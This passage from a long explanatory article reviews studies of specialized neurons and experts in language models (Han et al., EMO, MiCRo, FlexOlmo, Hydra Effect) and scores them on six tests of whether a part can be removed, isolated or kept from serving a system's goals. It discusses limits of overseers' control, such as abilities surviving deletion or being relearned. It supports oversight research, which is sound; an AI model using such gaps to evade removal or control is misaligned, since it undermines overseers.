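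For each task, the researchers took the top 0.1 percent of neurons. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. If each set contains 2,000 neurons, two tasks in the same domain share about 457 and two in different domains about 117, whereas random sets would share only a handful. The domains are therefore far from separate, and even tasks in the same domain rely mostly on different neurons.

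The pattern was still clear enough that a program grouping the tasks by overlap alone came close to reproducing the four domains. Its grouping scored 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

To check that these neurons mattered, Han and colleagues ablated the top neurons for one task and tested the model on another, for all 2,070 combinations. They ablated each neuron by replacing its activity with its value on the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when the tasks came from different domains.

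| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost on other tasks in the domain | Points lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The ablation result for social tasks was not statistically significant. The overall figure of 25.9 also depends heavily on the formal tasks, which supply 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations. Weighting the four domains equally would lower the average to about 19 points.

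Tasks in the same domain use similar words, so the overlap might reflect vocabulary instead of reasoning. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on GPT-2, an older model with only 124 million weights. It answered both prompts correctly in 77 percent of language pairs but only 3 to 9 percent of reasoning pairs. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning.

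If vocabulary alone produced the four groups, GPT-2 should have shown them too. But GPT-2 differs from the larger models in size and training as well as in ability, so the comparison cannot show that learning to reason caused the separation. In another check, the researchers grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were in meaning. The best of four such measures scored 0.39, half the score for neuron overlap.

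### What the ablations measured

Replacing a neuron's activity with its value on the alternative prompt gives the model evidence for the wrong answer, so it resembles a misleading form of brain stimulation more than a lesion, which would only silence the neuron. In one model, Han and colleagues also tried setting the neurons to their average activity. This reduced the loss within the formal domain from 32.9 points to 8.0, and within the physical domain from 14.9 to 1.8. Losses in other domains were smaller still, so the damage was still greatest within the neurons' own domain, but the model lost much less of each ability than in the headline results.

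The contrast also depends on counting only the most influential neurons. When the researchers took the top 5 percent for each task instead of the top 0.1 percent, overlap was 14.1 percent within domains and 10.2 percent across them. Larger sets overlap more by chance alone, but that does not explain all of the change. Below the top ranks, many neurons seem to serve several domains.

The team ranked only feed-forward neurons, so the attention components could be more or less specialized. None of the six models was a mixture-of-experts model, so the study does not show whether the experts in a model such as Kimi K2 would specialize in the same way.

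The match with the human brain is also partly an assumption. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has scanned people's brains during many of these tasks, and that they assigned those tasks to brain networks by hypothesis. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same layout, with two worked examples before the question. This shared layout could lead a model to use the same neurons for all seven, though much of that effect should cancel out because both prompts in a pair have the same layout.

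The match is weakest for the formal domain, which the researchers paired with the multiple-demand network. Because that network takes part in many kinds of difficult task, its counterpart in a language model should also help with hard physical and social problems. But ablating the formal neurons lowered performance in other domains by only 3.0 points, so they behave more like a specialized part than a general organizer.

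Other neurons may be more general. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small set that stays highly active across different tasks, which is different from becoming more active as tasks get harder.

### Studies that found less separation

In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) looked for neurons that specialize in academic subjects. They used three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights and sorted questions into four groups: quantitative reasoning, biology and medicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. They divided each neuron's average activity on one group by the sum of its averages on all four. A neuron that is equally active on all four groups scores 25 percent on each.

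None of the 939,008 neurons scored above 60 percent for any subject, but a simple program could identify the subject from the models' overall activity more than 85 percent of the time. As in the brain, researchers can decode information from a system that has no part dedicated to it.

The same method gave the opposite result for English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. Between 0.65 and 1.14 percent of neurons in each model scored above 60 percent for one of these. When the researchers ablated the neurons most selective for Chinese in the largest model, the probability it assigned to the correct next piece of Chinese text typically fell about 5,000 times further than when they ablated random neurons. For English, the corresponding difference was about 1 percent.

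The conflict with Han and colleagues may come partly from the categories. Questions about biology and history both require a model to recall facts, so it may need the same neurons for both. Armstrong's team also ranked neurons by how active they were, not by their effect on the answer, and used much smaller models.

The subject results are also less uniform than Armstrong and colleagues suggest. Compared with random ablation, ablating the 2 percent of neurons most selective for a subject lowered accuracy by an average of 12 to 18 more points on that subject and 3 to 8 more points on other subjects, depending on the model. This is a weak form of the contrast that Han's team found.

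The two studies agree about mathematics. Ablating the code-selective neurons cut accuracy on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 points more than random ablation, although the problems were in English. Ablating the English-selective neurons had a large effect in only one of the three models. Code and arithmetic also share neurons in the larger models, and both engage the multiple-demand network in people.

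Another way to avoid imposing categories is to let a program group the neurons. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for a model with 3 billion weights. Some groups specialized in programming, mathematics and writing whether the program made 10, 15 or 20 groups. Programming, mathematics and science were close together, and linguistics and translation often formed a hub between other groups. This supports some of the boundaries that Han's team drew, although a language model helped to name the groups by summarizing the texts that activated them most.

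Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, found that skills relying on similar modules did not fall into standard human categories such as memory, language and social cognition. They studied three models from the Llama 2 family, using "module" to mean a large block of weights. They removed weights to estimate which modules mattered for which sets of questions, linked each set to the mental skills it requires, and then grouped skills that relied on similar modules. Each group of modules still had its own mixture of skills.

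The researchers also trained the models further on questions that matched a community's skills. Training only the blocks in that community changed their weights the most, but it didn't clearly improve accuracy over training an equal number of random blocks, and training all the blocks worked best.

These results are compatible with specialized neurons. Han and colleagues found neurons for all four domains in the same middle and late layers, so a large block would probably contain several kinds of them. The training experiment also tests where a model can learn a skill, not which neurons it already uses.

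### Why training might separate tasks

One explanation for specialization in the brain is that using a small, dedicated set of neurons for each task saves energy. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, and active neurons use more of it than quiet ones. But a transformer performs the same calculations however active its neurons are, and its training does not penalize activity. The specialization in these models therefore shows that specialized parts can develop without pressure to save energy, though that pressure may still have shaped the brain.

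Han and colleagues propose that specialization prevents *interference*, which can happen in two ways. The first is during processing. To predict the end of a detective novel, a model may need to keep track of the grammar, the suspects' motives and the path of a bullet at once. If the same neurons carried all this information, the signals could get mixed up.

The second is during learning. Suppose that a single weight w serves two tasks. Arithmetic works best when w is 3 and judging emotions works best when w is 1, and the error on each task is the square of the distance from its best value:

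total error = (w − 3)² + (w − 1)²

The best compromise is w = 2, with an error of 1 on each task. If the model then trains on arithmetic alone, w moves to 3 and the error on emotions rises from 1 to 4. With a separate weight for each task, both errors can be zero, and training on one task does not raise the error on the other.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, because they did not vary how much the tasks interfered with one another. Armstrong and colleagues think the training text matters more. Chinese and English use almost entirely different characters and words, so learning from one leaves the neurons used for the other largely unchanged. Biology and physics share most of their vocabulary, so training keeps adjusting the same neurons for both. But social and physical problems in English also share much of their vocabulary, and their neurons still separated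 in the larger models. Researchers could compare the two explanations by training models from scratch on tasks that use the same words but need conflicting calculations.

### How far models and brains are alike

A more direct comparison uses language models to predict brain activity. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) made six specialized versions of each of three models, for sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract content. They made one set of these versions with instructions and another with further training. They used each version's internal activity to predict brain scans of 62 people who had listened to stories or read short passages.

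If models and brains divide up their work similarly, the social version should best predict activity in regions linked to social thinking, and likewise for the other versions. The researchers ranked the versions in each region, so a version with no special advantage would rank in the middle on average. The matching version ranked higher than that in all 18 combinations of model, method and set of scans, and 12 of these results were statistically significant. Models trained to write in pirate English and other odd styles changed far more internally but showed no such match.

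The effect is very small. Within its own region, the matching version's predictions correlated with brain activity about 0.001 more strongly than the other versions' did. Specialization left accuracy across the whole brain almost unchanged. Since instructions worked about as well as training, Sourati and colleagues think the original models already contained the relevant information. Even if they did, each kind of information may not have its own neurons.

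The best evidence that language models resemble brains is that similar tasks share resources in both. Han and colleagues compare this to echolocation, which evolved separately in bats and whales, and suggest that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems. But human brains separate social from physical reasoning, and the models may have picked up some of that division from the human-written text they learned from. The six models also have similar designs and learned from similar material, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent cases would be.

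Specialized neurons are physically arranged differently in brains and language models. The brain's face area is a patch of tissue that a surgeon can point to, partly because long connections in the brain use more space and energy. Neurons in a feed-forward layer have no meaningful positions, and engineers could shuffle them along with their connections without changing the model's output. Armstrong and colleagues found language-selective neurons scattered so widely that every block of 128 neighboring neurons contained some. The closest equivalent to a brain region in these models is a list of neurons, which researchers must identify separately for each model.

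## Whether specialized parts of a network can be separated like services

A developer who has a list of the neurons in a specialized part knows where to cut the network, but not whether the rest would keep working or whether the part could do anything by itself. Drexler wanted several kinds of control over a service, and a part of a network may allow only some of them. Six tests distinguish these kinds of control.

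1. Remove the part. The system should lose that part's function and nothing else.
2. Run it alone. The part should still do its job when the rest of the system is gone.
3. Test it alone. Its behavior in isolation should predict its behavior inside the system.
4. Replace it. A developer should be able to swap in another version without retraining the rest.
5. Deny it information. An overseer should be able to choose what the part receives.
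6. Keep it from serving the whole system's goals. An overseer should be able to let the part work for some purposes and not for others.

A separate translation service does well on all of these except the last. It translates threats and recipes alike, although its supplier can read each request and refuse it.

*Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) describes a similar list from engineering, the six operations that Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark identified in modular design. They include removing a module, replacing it and reusing it in another system. None of them concerns what information a module holds or whose purposes it serves, questions that designers of engines and disk drives rarely have to consider.

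### Near-decomposability

Few systems are either completely separable or completely inseparable. In 1962 Herbert Simon described systems as *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between their parts are weak but not negligible. Over a short time, each part of such a system behaves almost independently. Over a long time, each part depends on the others, but only on their overall state.

Simon's example was a building with well-insulated walls between the rooms. In a simplified version with two rooms, one starts at 30 degrees and the other at 10, and no heat escapes outside. Each hour,

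new temperature = (1 − c) × own temperature + c × other room's temperature

where c measures how much heat the wall lets through.

| Time | Thick wall (c = 0.01) | Thin wall (c = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0 and 10.0 | 30.0 and 10.0 |
| 1 hour | 29.8 and 10.2 | 26.0 and 14.0 |
| 10 hours | 28.2 and 11.8 | 20.1 and 19.9 |
| 100 hours | 21.3 and 18.7 | 20.0 and 20.0 |

With the thick wall, someone who ignored the second room could predict the first room's temperature to within 0.2 degrees for an hour, but would be off by almost 9 degrees after 100 hours. With the thin wall, they would be off by 4 degrees within the first hour.

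Whether part of a network can be separated from the rest depends on the length of the test as well as on the strength of the connections. A part might seem independent while the network answers one question, yet depend heavily on the rest during a task with thousands of steps. Han and colleagues used only short prompts in their ablations.

### Training experts to work in groups

A mixture-of-experts model seems easier to take apart than other networks, because its experts already have boundaries. For each piece of text, a layer of experts computes

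output = Σ p(i) × Eᵢ(x) + S(x)

Here x is the model's internal representation of the piece, p(i) is the router's score for expert i as a probability, and Eᵢ(x) is that expert's output. The sum covers only the chosen experts, and S is a shared expert like Kimi K2's, if the model has one. The router can choose different experts for each piece, so a single page about medicine may use nearly all the experts.

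Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, added one restriction during training: all the pieces in a document must choose from the same pool of experts. The router averages each expert's probability over the whole document, and the d experts with the highest averages form the pool. It then rescales the probabilities for each piece:

new p(i) = p(i) / (sum of p over the pool) if expert i is in the pool, and 0 if it is not

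Suppose a document has only two words, the pool has two places, and each word uses one expert.

| Expert | First word | Second word | Average | In the pool? | Second word, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.300 | Yes | 0.20 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.075 | No | 0 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.350 | Yes | 0.80 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.275 | No | 0 |

A standard model would send the second word to expert D, but EMO sends it to C because D does not suit the document as a whole. Nobody has to label the documents by subject. Words in one document usually concern the same subject, so experts that often share a pool come to specialize in related material.

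EMO has 14 billion weights and uses about 1 billion of them for each token. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 128 experts, one of them shared, and eight are active at a time. Wang and colleagues randomly varied the pool size between documents, because a model trained only with pools of 32 did worse when it later had 8 experts or all 128. They also trained a standard model with the same design on the same trillion tokens.

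They then tried to shrink both models for particular subjects, such as math or history. For each subject, they ran a few sample questions, kept the experts the router favored, and discarded the rest. With 25 percent of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the standard model about 10. With 12.5 percent, EMO lost about 3 and the standard model about 15. When both were cut to eight experts per layer, the standard model responded to a word problem by repeating "2005", while EMO solved it.

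The difference comes from what the experts learned. In the standard model, pieces of text that used similar experts tended to share surface features, such as being prepositions or definite articles. Text on every subject uses prepositions, so no small set of experts is enough for any one subject. In EMO, pieces of text that used similar experts tended to share a topic, such as health or US politics.

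This structure had a small price when the models used all their experts.

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests (average) | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers (average) | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO scored lower than the standard model on four of the five measures, and about one point lower on average across all five, although Wang and colleagues say that it matches the standard model. Both models are far weaker than current leading ones.

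The researchers also took out a group of 32 experts, trained it further, and put it back. The full model improved, but it did not do as well as the group had done alone. Testing only the isolated group would therefore have led to an overestimate of the combined model's performance.

### Experts modeled on brain networks

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, chose the specialties in advance, whereas EMO's designers let them emerge. Their design, MiCRo, copies each layer of an existing language model four times, and a router sends each piece of text to one copy. The four experts are inspired by brain networks: a language expert, a logic expert based on the multiple-demand network, a social expert based on the theory-of-mind network, and a world expert based on the default network.

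Training had three stages.

1. The researchers collected 3,055 worked answers to questions about logic, social situations and the world. Another language model assigned each sentence to one of the four experts, and each expert trained on its own sentences.
2. They froze the experts and trained only the router, on the same examples.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 general examples, with the router now free to choose.

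The division of labor from the first two stages largely remained after the third. The researchers then removed one expert at a time. Scores on two math tests fell sharply without the logic expert but rose slightly without the social expert, which seems to have been interfering with the math. In broader tests, some groups of questions depended on one expert and others on several.

The main text reports that removing MiCRo's language expert substantially lowered scores on every benchmark, though an appendix says only "most tasks". In all versions of the model, the early layers relied heavily on this expert, and other experts took over in later layers. Since MiCRo receives every problem as text, the language expert works more like a first stage of processing than like one skill among four.

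MiCRo performed about as well as an undivided model on some tests and worse on others. The version built from a model with 3 billion weights scored 57.2 percent on GSM8K, compared with 58.0 percent for an undivided model with matched training data. On MMLU, it scored 45.4 percent and the undivided model scored 48.6 percent.

### Necessary parts, sufficient parts and goals

Removing an expert, like lesioning part of a brain, can show that it is necessary for a function but not that it is sufficient. For example, an expert that only calculates may be necessary for answering arithmetic questions, but it could not read them by itself. Removal can also miss parts that are sufficient. If a model has two experts that can each do arithmetic, removing one changes nothing, so a developer who relied on removal might conclude that neither does arithmetic.

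MiCRo's ablations are evidence that particular experts are necessary for a skill. EMO's results are evidence that a small group of experts can be sufficient for one, at least when the group keeps the shared expert and the attention parts that serve the whole model. But even if the math group can do math alone, the discarded experts may also be able to do it, so a developer who wants to remove a dangerous skill needs to know what the remaining experts can do. Wang and colleagues suggest excluding groups linked to gambling or adult content from products for children, and restricting access to biomedical knowledge, but they leave this for future work.

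Neither kind of evidence reveals a model's goals. For example, two companies could train the same model further, one to give customers honest financial advice and the other to sell them bad loans. Both models would need arithmetic, so deleting the logic expert could lower their math scores by the same amount, and running that expert alone could produce the same answers in both cases.

### Experts from separate owners

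*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Drexler's idea of building a system from known components instead of dividing a whole system into parts. Its method is meant to let organizations contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. A newspaper, for example, could train an expert on its own articles and share only the expert.

Each owner starts with a copy of the same public model and adds a second expert to each layer. The public expert and the attention parts stay frozen while the new expert trains on the owner's data. The owner also trains one row of the router, a list of numbers r that gives the new expert's score for a piece of text:

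score = r · x + b

The dot means multiplying matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The constant b is negative, which makes the router less likely to choose the new expert. A developer combines the experts by putting them side by side and stacking their rows to form one router, and removes an expert by deleting it and its row.

The experts never train together, but the frozen public model serves as their common anchor. In one comparison, which left out two smaller refinements, training the experts without this anchor lowered the average score from 44.4 to 38.8. The public model alone scored 36.9.

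The finished system had eight experts and raised the average score on a wider set of tests from 42.4 to 52.4. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and hardly affected unrelated tasks. Shi and colleagues had also gone from four experts to eight simply by adding the new ones. Keeping the data separate lowered performance, though. The four-expert version of FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, compared with 51.5 for a model trained on all the same data together with about twice the computing power.

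Because only one expert trains on a newspaper's articles, removing that expert also removes the articles' influence, but it doesn't guarantee that the model loses a particular ability. Shi and colleagues also trained a separate model on each kind of data. The one trained on math scored 18.1 on coding tests, almost as high as the 22.4 of the one trained on code, while the public model scored 1.0. A developer who deleted the code expert to stop a model from programming might find that the math expert could still do much of the programming.

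### Networks that compensate and relearn

Removing a part can also have less effect than expected because the rest of the network compensates. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated layers of a language model with 7 billion weights as it completed factual statements. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the answer. Some late feed-forward layers normally reduce the probability of the most likely answer, and after the ablation they reduced it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of its lost contribution.

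Developers sometimes switch off random parts of a network during training, which could teach it to cope with losses, but this model was not trained that way. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models compensate, though imperfectly, even for the loss of a single attention head, one of the smaller units that make up an attention layer. Some of this compensation occurred in the last layer, where no later layer could take over, so backup parts cannot explain all of it.

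Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent compensation is not a reaction to damage at all. In their account, some units oppose a signal all the time, and the ablation merely removes what they were opposing. A unit's contribution to the correct answer follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the researchers remove the signal and −1 when they reverse it. The constant "own" is what the unit contributes without the signal, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to it. For example, a unit with own = 0.5 and γ = −2 contributes 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 in the intact model, so it works against the correct answer. After the ablation it contributes 0.5. Someone who compared only these two results might think that a backup had switched on, although the unit followed the same rule in both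 cases.

To test this, the researchers varied the signal in steps while four language models judged statements true or false. Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably: 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. The lines predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well. But the researchers had picked units linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Other tasks may also involve real backups.

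Under either explanation, when a developer deletes part of a network, performance drops by less than that part was contributing, and some of the ability survives.

Further training can restore much more. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to pick out names in text, then deleted the half of its neurons most closely linked to place names. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, but recovered to 0.915 after two more passes through the training data. The neurons that took over had often handled similar concepts before, much as reading takes over cortex already suited to it.

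The original training had taken only three passes, so the model did not relearn the task much faster than it had learned it. The recovery therefore does not show that a hidden trace of the skill survived. The method also did not always find the neurons that mattered. In DistilGPT2, another small model, deleting random neurons did more damage than deleting the chosen ones. Still, anyone who has the weights and suitable examples may be able to undo a deletion, as some brains recover a function after losing the region that served it.

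### Scores on the six tests

The scores below are rough judgments from these experiments and from the research on the brain.

| Test | Brain region | Standard mixture of experts | EMO | MiCRo | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it and lose only its function | Sometimes, mostly in adults | Unclear | Not tested | Partly: logic does better than language | Mostly, for news |
| Run it alone | No | Poorly | Yes, with the shared parts | Shown only in sample answers | Only with the public model's shared parts |
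| Test it alone | No | Poorly | Partly: results change when a group goes back in | Not tested | Partly: owners can test an expert with the public model |
| Replace it | No | No | Partly | Not tested | Probably: owners can add or remove experts |
| Deny it information | Partly: vision ignores many beliefs | No | No | No | During training only |
| Keep it from serving the whole system's goals | No | No | No | No | No |

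The artificial systems do worst on the last two tests. While the model runs, attention brings in information from anywhere earlier in the text, so an overseer cannot hide part of a request from one expert and show it to another. FlexOlmo keeps each owner's training data away from other owners' experts, but every expert it uses works on the same conversation.

An expert contributes whenever the router selects it, regardless of the model's goal. A developer can leave an expert out completely but cannot let it contribute to work on a vaccine while blocking it from work on a poison.

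### Training for separability

The brain does badly on the tests in the table, but evolution never selected it for them, because having a visual cortex that can be removed and run alone doesn't help an animal reproduce. Selection can favor modularity for other reasons. In simulations that Salatiello reviews, networks became modular when their environment kept changing but the subproblems stayed the same, and also when connections were penalized. Such pressures favor parts that can change independently or that need little wiring.

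The strongest reason for optimism is that designers can select for separability directly. EMO's training does this by restricting the model to a limited pool of experts for each document. It needed no subject labels and lowered overall performance by about one point. MiCRo developed a lasting division of labor from only three thousand examples. The standard model did poorly, but it was not trained for separability, so its results are weak evidence about what networks can do.

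Developers may not have to train a new model from scratch to get separable parts. Wang and colleagues took a standard model that had already trained on a trillion pieces of text and used document pools for only the last 50 billion. When they kept only a quarter of its experts, the resulting model lost 3.5 points on MMLU, more than EMO did but much less than the standard model. Designers could also train for clean removal by penalizing a network whenever it shows a skill while the experts for that skill are switched off.

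Visible groups of experts might also let an overseer watch which parts of a model are used, as Drexler proposed for services. For example, Wang and colleagues suggest checking an answer to a math question if the model relied heavily on experts for creative writing. This check would be useful only if the labels accurately described what the groups do, and the researchers have not tested it.

Size is one reason for caution, since EMO has about a seventieth as many weights as Kimi K2. Another is EMO's performance on broad tasks. Wang and colleagues left a catch-all category of general questions out of their averages. On those questions, in versions with less training, small groups of EMO's experts did worse than small models trained from scratch. The researchers see this as a sign that each group's abilities really are limited. But a component that plans long projects and assigns work to others,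 the kind that worried Ngo, would also have to deal with many subjects, so it may be the hardest part to confine to a small group of experts.
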